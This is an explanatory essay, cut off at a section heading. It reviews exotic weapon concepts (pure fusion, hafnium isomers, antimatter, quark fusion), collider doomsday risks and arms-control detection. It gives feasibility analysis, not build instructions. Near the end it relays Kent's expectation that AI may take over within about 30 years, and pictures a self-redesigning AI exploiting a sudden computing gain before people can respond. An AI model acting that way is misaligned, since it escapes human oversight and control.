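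The United States is expanding its fusion research, partly to support its nuclear weapons. In August 2026 the start-up Pacific Fusion began building a test machine in New Mexico, which Heatmap News' *Pacific Fusion Just Broke Ground on a $1 Billion Test Reactor* (2026) says should achieve a net energy gain by 2030. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted as nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), describes a design that links 156 modules, each the size of a shipping container. The machine is meant to expose weapons parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. NNSA (2026) signed an agreement to collaborate with the company but has not yet committed money or specific projects. The machine is not intended to eliminate the fission trigger, but it may show whether a cheaper and more compact device than NIF can ignite fusion, which would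 matter to anyone interested in a pure-fusion weapon.

### What pure fusion would do to controls on fissile material

A working pure-fusion weapon would undermine the controls that have kept the number of nuclear states at nine. Allison and Herzog explain that governments watch the production of fissile material because the last stages of building a weapon are much harder to observe. If a weapon didn't need this material, a state could pass every inspection and still build one. Existing nuclear states could also enlarge their arsenals without making more plutonium or enriched uranium, so a treaty capping production would no longer limit the number of warheads.

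How bad this would be depends on what replaced the fission trigger. If making or testing the weapon required a machine like NIF, other countries could watch for those machines, and a small group would be no better off than it is now. If the trigger were small and cheap, pure fusion would come close to Bostrom's easy nukes. No known law of physics rules out such a trigger, but decades of well-funded work haven't produced one.

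### The hafnium bomb

An atomic nucleus can hold extra energy in an excited state. Most excited nuclei release this energy almost at once, but a few, called nuclear isomers, hold it for much longer. The Pentagon was interested in one isomer, a form of hafnium-178 with a half-life of 31 years.

Each of its nuclei stores 2.45 million electronvolts (MeV), a unit of energy used for single particles, while a typical chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per molecule. That is about 1.3 trillion joules per kilogram, or 0.3 kilotons, which is roughly 300,000 times as much as TNT and a sixtieth as much as fission. A budget request from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for ambitious research, gave a lower figure of 10,000 times the energy of TNT, as quoted in AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research*.

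The energy is useful only if something can release it on demand. In January 1999 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, and his colleagues reported that they had released it with a dental X-ray machine. They aimed the machine at less than a millionth of a gram of the isomer and counted a few per cent more gamma rays than usual at two energies. The excess was less than three standard deviations above the background, which is weak evidence for such a surprising claim. Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) recounts that three critical comments soon followed, pointing out that the nuclei would have had to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than theory allows.

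The Pentagon was interested anyway. Peter Zimmerman, the last chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, attended an intelligence briefing on the subject. He writes in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb* that the Pentagon seemed to have estimated that a five-pound hafnium grenade could explode with a force of two kilotons. That is impossible, because five pounds of the pure isomer would store only about 0.7 kilotons of energy. The grenade would also have been too radioactive to hold, and nobody could have thrown it far enough to survive the explosion. Officials worried that Russia might be ahead, partly because it had a large, expensive site whose purpose they didn't know.

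Zimmerman asked JASON, a group of leading scientists who advise the US government, whether Collins had shown any effect, whether anyone could produce useful amounts of the isomer within 20 years, and whether many nuclei could be made to release their energy together. JASON answered no to all three questions, called the experiment "inconclusive, at best", and suggested a better one.

A team from three national laboratories carried it out at Argonne, near Chicago, with an X-ray beam about 100,000 times as intense as Collins's. In 2001 they reported no effect. Collins objected that aluminium in the target had blocked the X-rays that mattered. The team removed the aluminium, repeated the experiment in 2002 and again found no effect. Collins then said there had been too little of the isomer. That year his group reported a somewhat stronger effect, at four standard deviations, from a large X-ray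 facility in Japan. A Moscow theorist calculated that the mechanism Collins's group proposed was far too weak to explain it. James Carroll, who had left the group, ran several experiments with new colleagues and found no effect either.

The null results are much stronger evidence than the positive ones, because a real effect should grow with the intensity of the beam, and this one disappeared when the beam was more intense. Nobody outside Collins's group had reproduced it. In 2002, a review by the Institute for Defense Analyses, requested by the Pentagon, concluded that the 1999 paper was flawed and should not have passed peer review.

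### How the money kept coming

Late in 2002, after both failed replications, DARPA set up a panel to study how to produce the isomer on a large scale. It invited Collins to speak at the first meeting. William Herrmannsfeldt, a physicist on the panel, begged the chairman to invite someone from the Argonne team too, but the chairman refused because it would be "too disruptive". In August 2003 Herrmannsfeldt and four other panel members asked for an independent review of the evidence before anyone planned production. DARPA had a two-year budget of $30 million for the work and cut it roughly in half in 2004.

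The armed services committees in Congress refused to authorise the $4 million that DARPA requested for 2005. Zimmerman recalls that a magazine cover story with a picture of the hand grenade then drew the attention of the committees that control spending, and within months the law forbade the Pentagon to spend money on isomers. The Energy Department then paid for another experiment. Zimmerman suggested using computers to hide which target was being measured, so that the experimenters couldn't tune their instruments to get the result they wanted. The experimenters rejected this and all his other suggestions. An official later called the experiment a success, but nobody had published the results when Zimmerman wrote his account in 2007.

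The dispute also mattered for arms control. Supporters argued that an isomer bomb wouldn't count as a nuclear weapon because it used neither fission nor fusion, so states could test it despite the test-ban treaties. State Department lawyers called this nonsense. A physically impossible weapon can still start an arms race if enough governments believe in it. Herrmannsfeldt was sure the isomer bomb couldn't work, but he worried about how countries without nuclear weapons would react to the Pentagon's plans.

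Collins's claim would not have led to a weapon even if it had been true. Herrmannsfeldt calculated from Collins's own figures that it would take 16 MeV of X-rays on average to release 2.45 MeV from the isomer. An explosive would need a chain reaction, which he calculated was impossible because too much of the released energy is lost before it can trigger another nucleus. Existing accelerators could make only millionths of a gram of the isomer, and a weapon would have needed enormously expensive new plants.

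AI could calculate the properties of the hundreds of known isomers and look for a better one. But a nucleus keeps its energy for decades only because every easy way of losing it is blocked, which also makes the energy hard to release on purpose. An isomer that was easy to trigger would be more likely to decay on its own. X-rays or gamma rays are known to release energy from one natural isomer, tantalum-180, but this takes 2.8 MeV photons and has no obvious practical use. AI might help somebody find an exception to this trade-off, if one exists.

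### How much antimatter makes a kiloton

Antimatter has the opposite problem, because it goes off as soon as it touches ordinary matter. Dividing a kiloton's 4.2 trillion joules by c² gives 47 milligrams of mass. Ordinary matter supplies half of that, so one kiloton takes about 23 milligrams of antimatter. Part of the energy would escape as neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, so the explosion would be somewhat weaker than a kiloton.

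Nobody is close to making 23 milligrams. CERN's *Making antimatter* estimates that the laboratory could make at most about a billionth of a gram a year if it used its accelerators for nothing else. At that rate, making enough for one kiloton would take 23 million years. In 2005 Rolf Landua, an antimatter physicist at CERN, estimated the output at about ten billionths of a gram a year, which would cut the time to 2.3 million years. CERN's *Angels and Demons*, which answers questions about Dan Brown's novel about an antimatter bomb, assumes 10 million antiprotons (the antimatter counterparts of protons) per second, which gives 46 million years. The lowest CERN estimate, less than a trillionth of a gram a year from the present antimatter facility, gives more than 23 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. All the antimatter CERN has ever made comes to less than ten billionths of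 a gram, which would have released less energy than half a kilogram of TNT if it had been stored and annihilated at once.

The electricity is just as far out of reach. CERN uses about a billion times as much energy to make antimatter as the antimatter contains, or 25 million billion kilowatt-hours per gram. Making 23 milligrams would take about 580 trillion kilowatt-hours, roughly what the world generates in 19 years. At Nielsen's 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $29 trillion.

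### Why making antimatter wastes so much energy

CERN makes antiprotons by firing fast protons at a block of metal. About four collisions in a million produce a proton-antiproton pair. The rest of the energy goes into heat and other particles, most of them very short-lived. The antiprotons fly off in many directions, and CERN catches only some of them.

Each incoming proton carries about 28 times the energy in an antiproton's mass, and it takes about 250,000 collisions to make one antiproton. Even if CERN caught every antiproton, it would therefore use about 7 million times as much energy as it stored. Better engineering after the collision could improve the process up to about 140-fold. Going much further would require a better way of turning energy into antimatter.

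Even a perfect process for making antimatter would use twice the energy the antimatter contains, because every antiproton is made together with a proton.

| Energy spent for each unit stored in antimatter | Electricity for one kiloton | Cost at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (CERN) | 580 trillion kilowatt-hours | $29 trillion |
| 7 million (CERN's method with every antiproton caught) | 4 trillion kilowatt-hours | $200 billion |
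| 1,000 | 580 million kilowatt-hours | $29 million |
| 2 (the minimum that physics allows) | 1.2 million kilowatt-hours | $58,000 |

Making antimatter always takes at least as much energy as it gives back, so, as CERN often explains, it can never be a source of energy. That doesn't rule out a bomb, which only has to release energy quickly, and whose maker may accept losing most of the energy that went in. The last row is close to Nielsen's price for a kiloton of electricity. Antimatter bombs are therefore expensive because the only known methods are extremely inefficient, not because of conservation of energy.

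Nielsen lists an easy way to make antimatter among the dangerous discoveries that scientists might be tempted to look for, but nobody knows of one. Physicists understand the collisions that produce antimatter well, and their theories predict the same spray of unwanted particles that CERN observes. CERN notes that physicists knew an atomic bomb was a real possibility years before anyone built one, although it surprised the public. The public now expects an antimatter bomb, which CERN says physicists have long known nobody can build in practice. Admiral Leahy wrongly doubted the atomic bomb because he didn't know how it worked. Physicists' scepticism about an antimatter bomb is more credible because they understand antimatter, although a new production process could still surprise them.

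### Storing antimatter

Even if production became cheap, someone would have to keep the antimatter away from all ordinary matter, including air, until it was used. In March 2026 physicists at CERN loaded 92 antiprotons into a portable trap and drove them around the site by truck for half an hour. They lost none and stored them for more than a month, according to Prisma++'s *Antiproton storage and transport records achieved* (2026). This was an advance for precision measurement, but 23 milligrams would contain about 14 billion trillion antiprotons, compared with the 92 in the trap.

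Antiprotons all have the same electric charge, so they repel one another. CERN puts the limit for one trap at about a trillion particles, which would release less energy than a tenth of a gram of TNT. A one-kiloton bomb would need about 14 billion such traps. Better traps would not solve the problem, because holding 23 milligrams of antiprotons inside a sphere one metre in radius would take over 5,000 times as much energy as the antimatter would release.

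Antihydrogen avoids the repulsion because each atom combines an antiproton with a positron, the antimatter counterpart of an electron, and so has no overall charge. But the electric fields that hold antiprotons therefore have almost no effect on it. Physicists have trapped antihydrogen with magnets, though only in tiny numbers. Gerald Gabrielse, a physicist who worked on this, told Live Science's *The Truth about Angels, Demons and Antimatter* that the atoms could in theory clump together. It is an open question whether a clump would release all its energy at once or blow itself apart first.

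An antimatter bomb would also be dangerous to its owner, because any failure of the trap would set it off. Landua pointed out that states that could afford one already have far more powerful hydrogen bombs. Berkeley Lab (2009) called an antimatter bomb "utterly implausible" with current or foreseeable technology, and that judgement still holds for both producing and storing antimatter.

### Fusion between quarks

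Protons and neutrons are made of smaller, light particles called quarks, but accelerators can make particles that contain heavier ones, called charm and bottom quarks. In 2017 physicists at CERN found a particle with two charm quarks, and its mass showed that the two were bound together very strongly. Karliner and Rosner (2017), in *Quark-level analogue of nuclear fusion with doubly-heavy baryons*, calculated that when two particles with one charm quark each collide, the quarks can rearrange so that both charm quarks end up in the same particle, releasing 12 MeV. With bottom quarks they predicted 138 MeV, give or take 12. The fusion of deuterium and tritium in a hydrogen bomb releases about 18 MeV.

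That comparison made headlines, and Karliner told a reporter that the result had scared him at first. He stopped worrying because bottom quarks don't last long enough for anyone to use them. Karliner and Rosner give the lifetime of one particle containing a bottom quark as 1.6 trillionths of a second. With ten times the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, it would travel about a millimetre before decaying. They call such particles "stable" only in comparison with the fusion reaction, which is at least ten billion times faster. A hydrogen bomb works because its fuel is already there in bulk when the reaction starts. Nobody could stockpile bottom quarks, and the reaction doesn't produce new ones to sustain it.

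Quark fusion also fails as a weapon because making the particles takes far more energy than fusing them would release. The two particles that fuse have a combined mass equivalent to about 11,240 MeV, and an accelerator has to supply most of that energy. Fusion would release 138 MeV, or about 1.2% of the total. Deuterium doesn't have this problem because it occurs in nature with the energy already in it.

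### Which obstacles intelligence could remove

| Idea | Energy of one kilogram | What better knowledge might improve | What physics fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure fusion | 80 kilotons | The size and cost of the trigger | How hot and dense the fuel must become |
| Hafnium isomer | 0.3 kilotons | The cost of production | Weak response to X-rays, and too much energy lost for a chain reaction |
| Antimatter, counting the matter it meets | 21,500 kilotons | Most of the waste in production, and the storage of antihydrogen | The energy needed for every particle, and the repulsion between antiprotons |
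| Bottom-quark fusion | about 260 kilotons | Nothing that would make a weapon | Lifetimes of about a trillionth of a second |

A superintelligence could no more make bottom quarks last longer or antiprotons attract one another than anyone else can. The known physics weighs against a hafnium weapon, and the remaining possibility is an isomer that behaves differently. Antimatter is harder to classify, because the billionfold waste in producing it isn't a law of nature. But reducing that waste enough would take a process nobody has thought of, and a weapon would then need a second breakthrough, in storage.

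Pure fusion is the only one of the four whose remaining obstacle looks mainly like engineering. AI is therefore most likely to make a difference there, but it would still need experiments. NIF's designers had powerful simulations for years before they achieved ignition, and they still learn from each shot how the fuel behaves. An AI that designed a smaller trigger would also have to check its calculations on machines that cost a billion dollars or more and that very few states have.

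## Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

A bomb can release only the energy it carries, but a runaway process, like the fire on Nielsen's imaginary planet, would feed on its surroundings, so a microscopic trigger could destroy everything. Physicists first worried about this during the Manhattan Project, when they asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent reviews the episode in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) and finds that the Los Alamos analysis gave convincing reasons why the air wouldn't burn. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the analysis that could have produced such a number, and Hans Bethe, a key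 figure in the work, suggested that Compton had made it up.

Similar fears arose in 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that collides gold nuclei. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for the laboratory's director by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined three possible catastrophes: strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay.

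### Strangelets

Protons and neutrons are made of two kinds of light quark, called up and down. A heavier kind, the strange quark, normally decays into lighter ones. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter containing all three kinds might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Nuclei would not turn into this "strange matter" by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to change at once. But a small piece of strange matter, called a strangelet, might convert the quarks one at a time. If it had a negative charge, it would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

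Jaffe and colleagues list four conditions that would all have to hold, and doubt each of them:

- Strange matter must be stable without outside pressure. Searches have found no sign of it anywhere, and rough calculations make its stability unlikely but not impossible.
- Very small lumps must survive long enough to do harm. Surface effects should make them unstable, as they do light nuclei.
- A collider must be able to make such a lump. Violent collisions are a poor way to do it, and theory suggests that RHIC would do worse than less powerful machines.
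- The most stable form must have a negative charge. Strange quarks are heavier and so should be slightly scarcer, which leaves a positive charge. Forces strong enough to reverse this would also tend to break the matter apart.

Measurements at RHIC later supported the third point. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) used these measurements in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* to assess the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest machine. They concluded that the LHC would make even fewer strangelets than RHIC, if strangelets exist at all.

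### Black holes

In Einstein's theory of gravity, the attraction between two particles is far too weak for a collider to make a black hole. Jaffe and colleagues found that, even on deliberately generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would be 10²² times too weak. Some speculative theories add extra dimensions of space, which would make gravity much stronger at very short distances. If one of these theories is right, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes.

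Physicists expect such a black hole to vanish almost instantly by giving off particles, a process called Hawking radiation. Nobody has observed this radiation directly, but quantum theory also gives a simpler reason to expect the black hole to vanish. If colliding quarks can form it, it can turn back into the same sorts of particles. The fear is that both reasons are wrong and a black hole could settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it.

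### Vacuum decay

Empty space still contains fields, and the vacuum is the state in which they have settled. A metastable vacuum is stable for now but could in principle change to a lower-energy state, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If a large enough bubble of the lower-energy state formed, it would expand at almost the speed of light. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that the change would release enormous energy and alter the particles that make up all known forms of matter.

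The main reason to suspect that our vacuum is metastable comes from the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and every force except gravity, seems to predict a lower state at very high energies. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, puts the start of the instability at about 10 billion GeV (a GeV is 1,000 MeV), roughly 700,000 times the energy of an LHC collision. But the prediction depends on quantities such as the mass of the top quark, which are still uncertain enough that the vacuum could be completely stable. If it is metastable, it is extremely unlikely to decay by itself.

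### Nature's own collisions

Some cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have far more energy than any accelerator can provide. In 1983 Hut and the astronomer Martin Rees used them to assess whether collisions in an accelerator could start vacuum decay. They calculated that cosmic rays have collided with each other at energies of up to 100 billion GeV, about 7 million times the LHC's, in the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach us. If any of those collisions had started vacuum decay, the bubble would have reached us too.

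Hut soon extended the argument to heavy nuclei, and Jaffe and colleagues later updated the figures. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies have taken place in that region, while RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ over its lifetime. This limits the chance of a catastrophe to about 2 in 10³⁶ if iron and gold behave alike. The limit rises to 2 in 10²⁶ if only nuclei as heavy as gold are counted, because they are much rarer in cosmic rays.

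Ellis and colleagues estimated how many cosmic rays strike the Earth with at least the collision energy of the LHC. About 250,000 arrive every second, or more than 3 × 10²² since the planet formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was due to record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun has been through about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10³¹.

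The comparison with cosmic rays has an important weakness for black holes and strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products keep moving and may pass right through the Earth. Two collider beams meet head-on, so their products can be slow enough to stay. This makes little difference to vacuum decay, because a bubble would expand whatever its speed.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines the case in which microscopic black holes never evaporate. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. Neutral ones might pass through the Earth and the Sun, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them.

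A trapped black hole would then grow at a rate that depends on the distance below which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is under about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is over about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs astronomers can still see. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies at every possible distance.

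The evidence on strangelets is weaker. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron in the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon, but a fast-moving strangelet might break up before it could do any damage. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, a 1999 paper by Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, therefore considers rare collisions in open space that leave their products almost at rest. New stars would sweep up any strangelets and explode, so the number of exploding stars limits how often this happens. Jaffe and colleagues report that this argument has a gap too, because a strangelet might last long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before it reached a star. They consider the assumptions needed to escape the evidence far-fetched, and rely mainly on their theoretical case against the four conditions.

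### Survivors as witnesses

Our survival is biased evidence that such catastrophes are rare, because nobody would be here to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to correct for this bias. If catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe had destroyed them. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural events of this kind destroy a planet like ours less than once in a billion years.

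A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, identifies an error in the reasoning. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time doesn't depend on when it formed, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about that rate. The calculation works only for catastrophes that also stop new planets from forming. Vacuum decay is plausibly one of these, since it would destroy the space in which planets form. The calculation may therefore hold in the case where it is most needed. The evidence from the Moon and white dwarfs is much less biased, because people could have survived their destruction and noticed it.

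### How small a risk is small enough?

In their first report (1999), Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon's survival to calculate several limits on the strangelet risk. On less favourable assumptions, the limits were 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 over RHIC's ten-year life. They said these left "a comfortable margin of error". In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) contrasts this with the practice of American regulators of private companies, who often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

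Kent objected that the size of the loss matters as well as its probability. A 2 in 100,000 chance of killing 6 billion people, the world's population at the time, gives an expected 120,000 deaths. He repeats the point in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), rounding the expected deaths to 100,000. The limit from exploding stars was a thousand times lower, at 2 in 100 million, but still allows 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

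The figure of 100,000 deaths is an upper limit from this particular evidence, not a forecast, and Kent accepts that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He objected that physicists had presented the limits as reassuring by themselves. Jaffe and colleagues later removed the reassuring language, tightened the limits about tenfold and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. By then, as Kent understands it, the government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version.

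Kent also calculated a risk limit consistent with British policy on nuclear waste, which did not accept more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people. Allowing the same expected number of deaths from a disaster that kills everyone on Earth gives a yearly limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵. The head of CERN's safety panel called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Others objected that Kent's standard ignores the benefits of research and could stop almost any experiment. He replied that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have greatly lowered the upper limits on RHIC's estimated risk, and that people with no stake in an experiment should help decide beforehand what risk is acceptable. Johnson would let American courts review such decisions, because an agency that wants to run an experiment is poorly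 placed to judge its dangers.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Even an extremely low calculated risk is only as good as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in a million, making the total risk about a thousand times what the report gives.

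The table shows how the result changes with the two guesses, using today's population of about 8.2 billion.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Chance of catastrophe if it is wrong | Total risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | 1 in a billion | about 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | about 16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 830 |
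| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 8,200 |

Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the best-known ones. The calculation based on exploding stars has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the calculation was meant to establish.

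*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how physicists abandoned some of their reasons for thinking that black holes from colliders posed no danger as theory changed, and replaced them with new ones. CERN's safety case relied on Hawking radiation in 2003 and on several arguments by 2008. Critics can take this history as a sign that physicists reached the conclusion before they had the arguments for it. But Ord and colleagues also recommend adding independent arguments, since the safety case would then fail only if all of them did. They praise Giddings and Mangano for doing this, although they still wanted further analysis before the LHC started.

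The chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong is the hardest number to estimate. A mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make an experiment dangerous. If somebody miscounted exploding stars, for example, a dangerous strangelet would still need all four of its unlikely properties. That is a reason to choose a low number, but Ord and colleagues are right that someone has to justify it. The LHC's safe record since then helps little, because a machine with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing disaster would very probably have run safely too.

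### Accidents and deliberate engineering

The cosmic-ray argument shows that collisions like those in a collider won't accidentally cause a catastrophe, because nature has already produced them in vast numbers without disaster. It doesn't cover arrangements of matter and energy that nature has never produced. A designer who wanted a catastrophe could look for those, just as a directed search can find a molecule that random mixing would miss.

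Deliberate design matters less for strangelets and black holes than for vacuum decay. The charge of stable strange matter is fixed by nature, so if it is positive, no designer can make a dangerous strangelet. Nor could a designer stop a microscopic black hole from evaporating. Vacuum decay is a more open question. Strumia calculates that a collision between a few particles would almost never start it, whatever their energy, because many particles would have to disturb the Higgs field together. Cosmic rays have collided in pairs and perhaps occasionally in threes, but never in such large groups at the necessary energy, so their harmless record doesn't prove that a deliberate attempt would fail.

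Cheap electricity would not help, because the difficulty is concentrating energy into a tiny space. An ordinary baseball hit involves far more energy than a collision at RHIC, as Jaffe and colleagues point out, but it spreads that energy over a huge number of atoms. Strumia discusses only imaginary machines, with energies far beyond those of any existing or planned collider, and calls them unrealistic. He concludes that even if the vacuum is unstable, fundamental physics has "a significant safety factor" built in.

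Vacuum decay would also be useless for winning a war, because it would kill the attacker and everyone the attacker cared about. It could appeal only to people who wanted everything to end. Nobody could defend against it, because the bubble would arrive at almost the speed of light.

### What physicists think

*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 105 researchers with relevant expertise, of whom 20 replied. Some of those who declined feared that journalists would use the results to suggest that present experiments are dangerous. Because so few replied, the survey is better evidence of which arguments physicists find persuasive than of what the profession believes.

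On average, the 20 put the chance that our vacuum is metastable at 45.6%. Seven answered between 70% and 95%, mostly because the Standard Model predicts it. Seven answered 10% or less, often because they expect unknown physics to make the vacuum stable. The other six chose 50%, and many of them said they meant "unknowable".

Stone and colleagues then asked how likely it was that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably trigger vacuum decay, assuming the vacuum is metastable. They report a mean of 18.8%, but most answers were at the extremes.

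| Answer | Number of people | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | It would have happened already, the energy needed is too high, or experiments act only locally |
| 10% | 1 | Artificial black holes might trigger it |
| 50% | 1 | The question calls for pure speculation |
| 90% to 100% | 5 | A determined civilisation could eventually do anything that physics allows |
| Not described | 2 | |

Almost nobody thought the chance was near 19%. That mean combines two incompatible views, and a few more people on either side would have changed it a lot. It also appears to be wrong, because five answers of at least 90%, plus the 10% and the 50%, give a mean of at least 25.5% across 20 people, even if the two undescribed answers were zero.

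Neither side's main argument about whether vacuum decay could be triggered is conclusive. One side argues that the heat of the early universe or billions of years of natural collisions would already have triggered it. But Strumia finds that great heat also helps to stabilise the Higgs field, and that natural collisions never brought enough particles together. The other side argues that physics allows it, but a device to trigger it may still be impossible to build, because no machine could survive the conditions or deliver the energy precisely enough.

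Respondents were also considering technology far beyond anything people could build, such as a particle accelerator with the radius of the Sun, over 100,000 times as wide as the LHC. Those who thought vacuum decay possible generally expected it to be very hard to trigger, even for a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy. The survey therefore doesn't estimate what AI might make possible this century, and Stone and colleagues call the near-term risk "vanishingly small".

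### Could AI find such physics?

During 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Mathematics suits them because it needs no laboratory. A proof follows from its assumptions, and a person or a computer can check every step. Physicists also have to find out which assumptions describe the real world, and several theories may fit everything they have measured so far.

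For vacuum decay, an AI could work out what the Standard Model implies about the Higgs field. People already use AI for related work, and Strumia extended his paper in 2026 with help from Claude and ChatGPT. But whether the model predicts decay depends on the mass of the top quark, and Strumia expects that measuring it precisely enough will take a new collider. The Standard Model also may not hold at the high energies involved. Half of the physicists in the survey said that they would need theories beyond it to become more certain. An AI could propose hundreds of these theories, but physicists would need new data to tell which was right.

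The strangelet question is closer to mathematics. Jaffe and colleagues explain that physicists already have the full theory of the forces between quarks, but can't yet solve its equations well enough to tell whether strange matter is stable. A much better mathematician might settle this without new experiments. If strange matter is unstable, as expected, proving it would rule out the danger more firmly than any count of cosmic rays. If it is stable, someone would have learned of a possible catastrophe by calculation alone, though making a strangelet would still be a separate and probably very difficult problem.

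AI could also speed up experiments, by designing better detectors or finding patterns in data that physicists have already collected. But a collider takes years to build, which gives other people time to examine what it is for. If an AI suggested creating conditions that nature has never produced, the cosmic-ray argument would no longer apply, and the case for safety would depend on theory alone.

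### Kent's case for getting there first

In his April 2026 essay, Kent considers what physics could still do for humanity if people have perhaps 30 years left to direct it before AI takes over. He sees "no plausible reason" to expect a new way of releasing energy in that time. A discovery like cold fusion, which a few mavericks still hope for, might bring cheap power and also cheap radiation weapons. But subatomic physics has produced nothing comparable since the 1930s, and essentially no serious theory of undiscovered particles suggests that it will.

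Rutherford reasoned the same way shortly before the discovery of fission, and he was wrong. But radioactivity had already shown that atomic nuclei hold enormous energy, so physicists knew where to look. Nothing known today suggests another such store of energy that people could tap. This makes Kent's scepticism more convincing than Rutherford's, although it is based on known physics and can't rule out a surprise.

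Kent thinks new physics is more likely to transform computing. He suspects that quantum theory is incomplete, and some possible replacements would allow much more powerful computers. In the most extreme versions, solving a hard problem would be little harder than checking the answer. Kent doubts that anyone could control a device precisely enough for that, but considers a smaller gain plausible. He puts the chance that nature allows measurements beyond those of quantum theory at 10%, the chance that these would make computing much more powerful in principle at 4%, and the chance that this happens in the medium term at 1%. He gives another 1% chance in the medium term to a separate route, through new laws connected with consciousness.

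Kent acknowledges that many physicists would put these numbers far lower. One colleague has bet him 100 cases of wine to one that physics will not go beyond standard quantum measurement by 2040, which makes sense only if the colleague thinks the chance is below about 1%. Kent replies that scientists have always been overconfident in their current theories, and that even probabilities a thousand times smaller than his could justify research because the effects would be so large. He also recognises the danger that this reasoning can make any sufficiently dramatic possibility seem to need attention, however improbable.

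If such a discovery is possible, Kent wants humans to make it while they are still designing AI systems and building in values and limits. An AI that was already redesigning itself could use a sudden gain in computing power before anyone could respond. But physicists publish their results, so an early discovery would also reach AI developers sooner, and it would help only if they used the extra time to make their systems safer.

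## Using AI to find secret weapons programmes

Nobody has found a practical nuclear-scale weapon that works without fissile material. A state that wants to build nuclear weapons in secret therefore has to produce the material or divert it from civilian use, and other governments can try to stop it if they find out in time. AI could help those governments detect a secret programme, but it could also speed the programme up, leaving them less time to detect it.

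### What detection looks for

Inspectors use accounts, seals and cameras to check that the material a state has declared is still where it should be. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

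Finding a plant that a state has not declared is harder. The signs include construction and heat that satellites can see, traces of nuclear material in the environment, purchases of specialised equipment and, at the end, the shock of a test explosion. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding undeclared plants. The IAEA relies on tips from intelligence agencies, which publish little about how they work.

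Both tasks produce far more data than people can study, and nearly all of it is innocent. So far, people have therefore mostly used AI to sort the data and pass a small part of it to a person.

### Surveillance cameras

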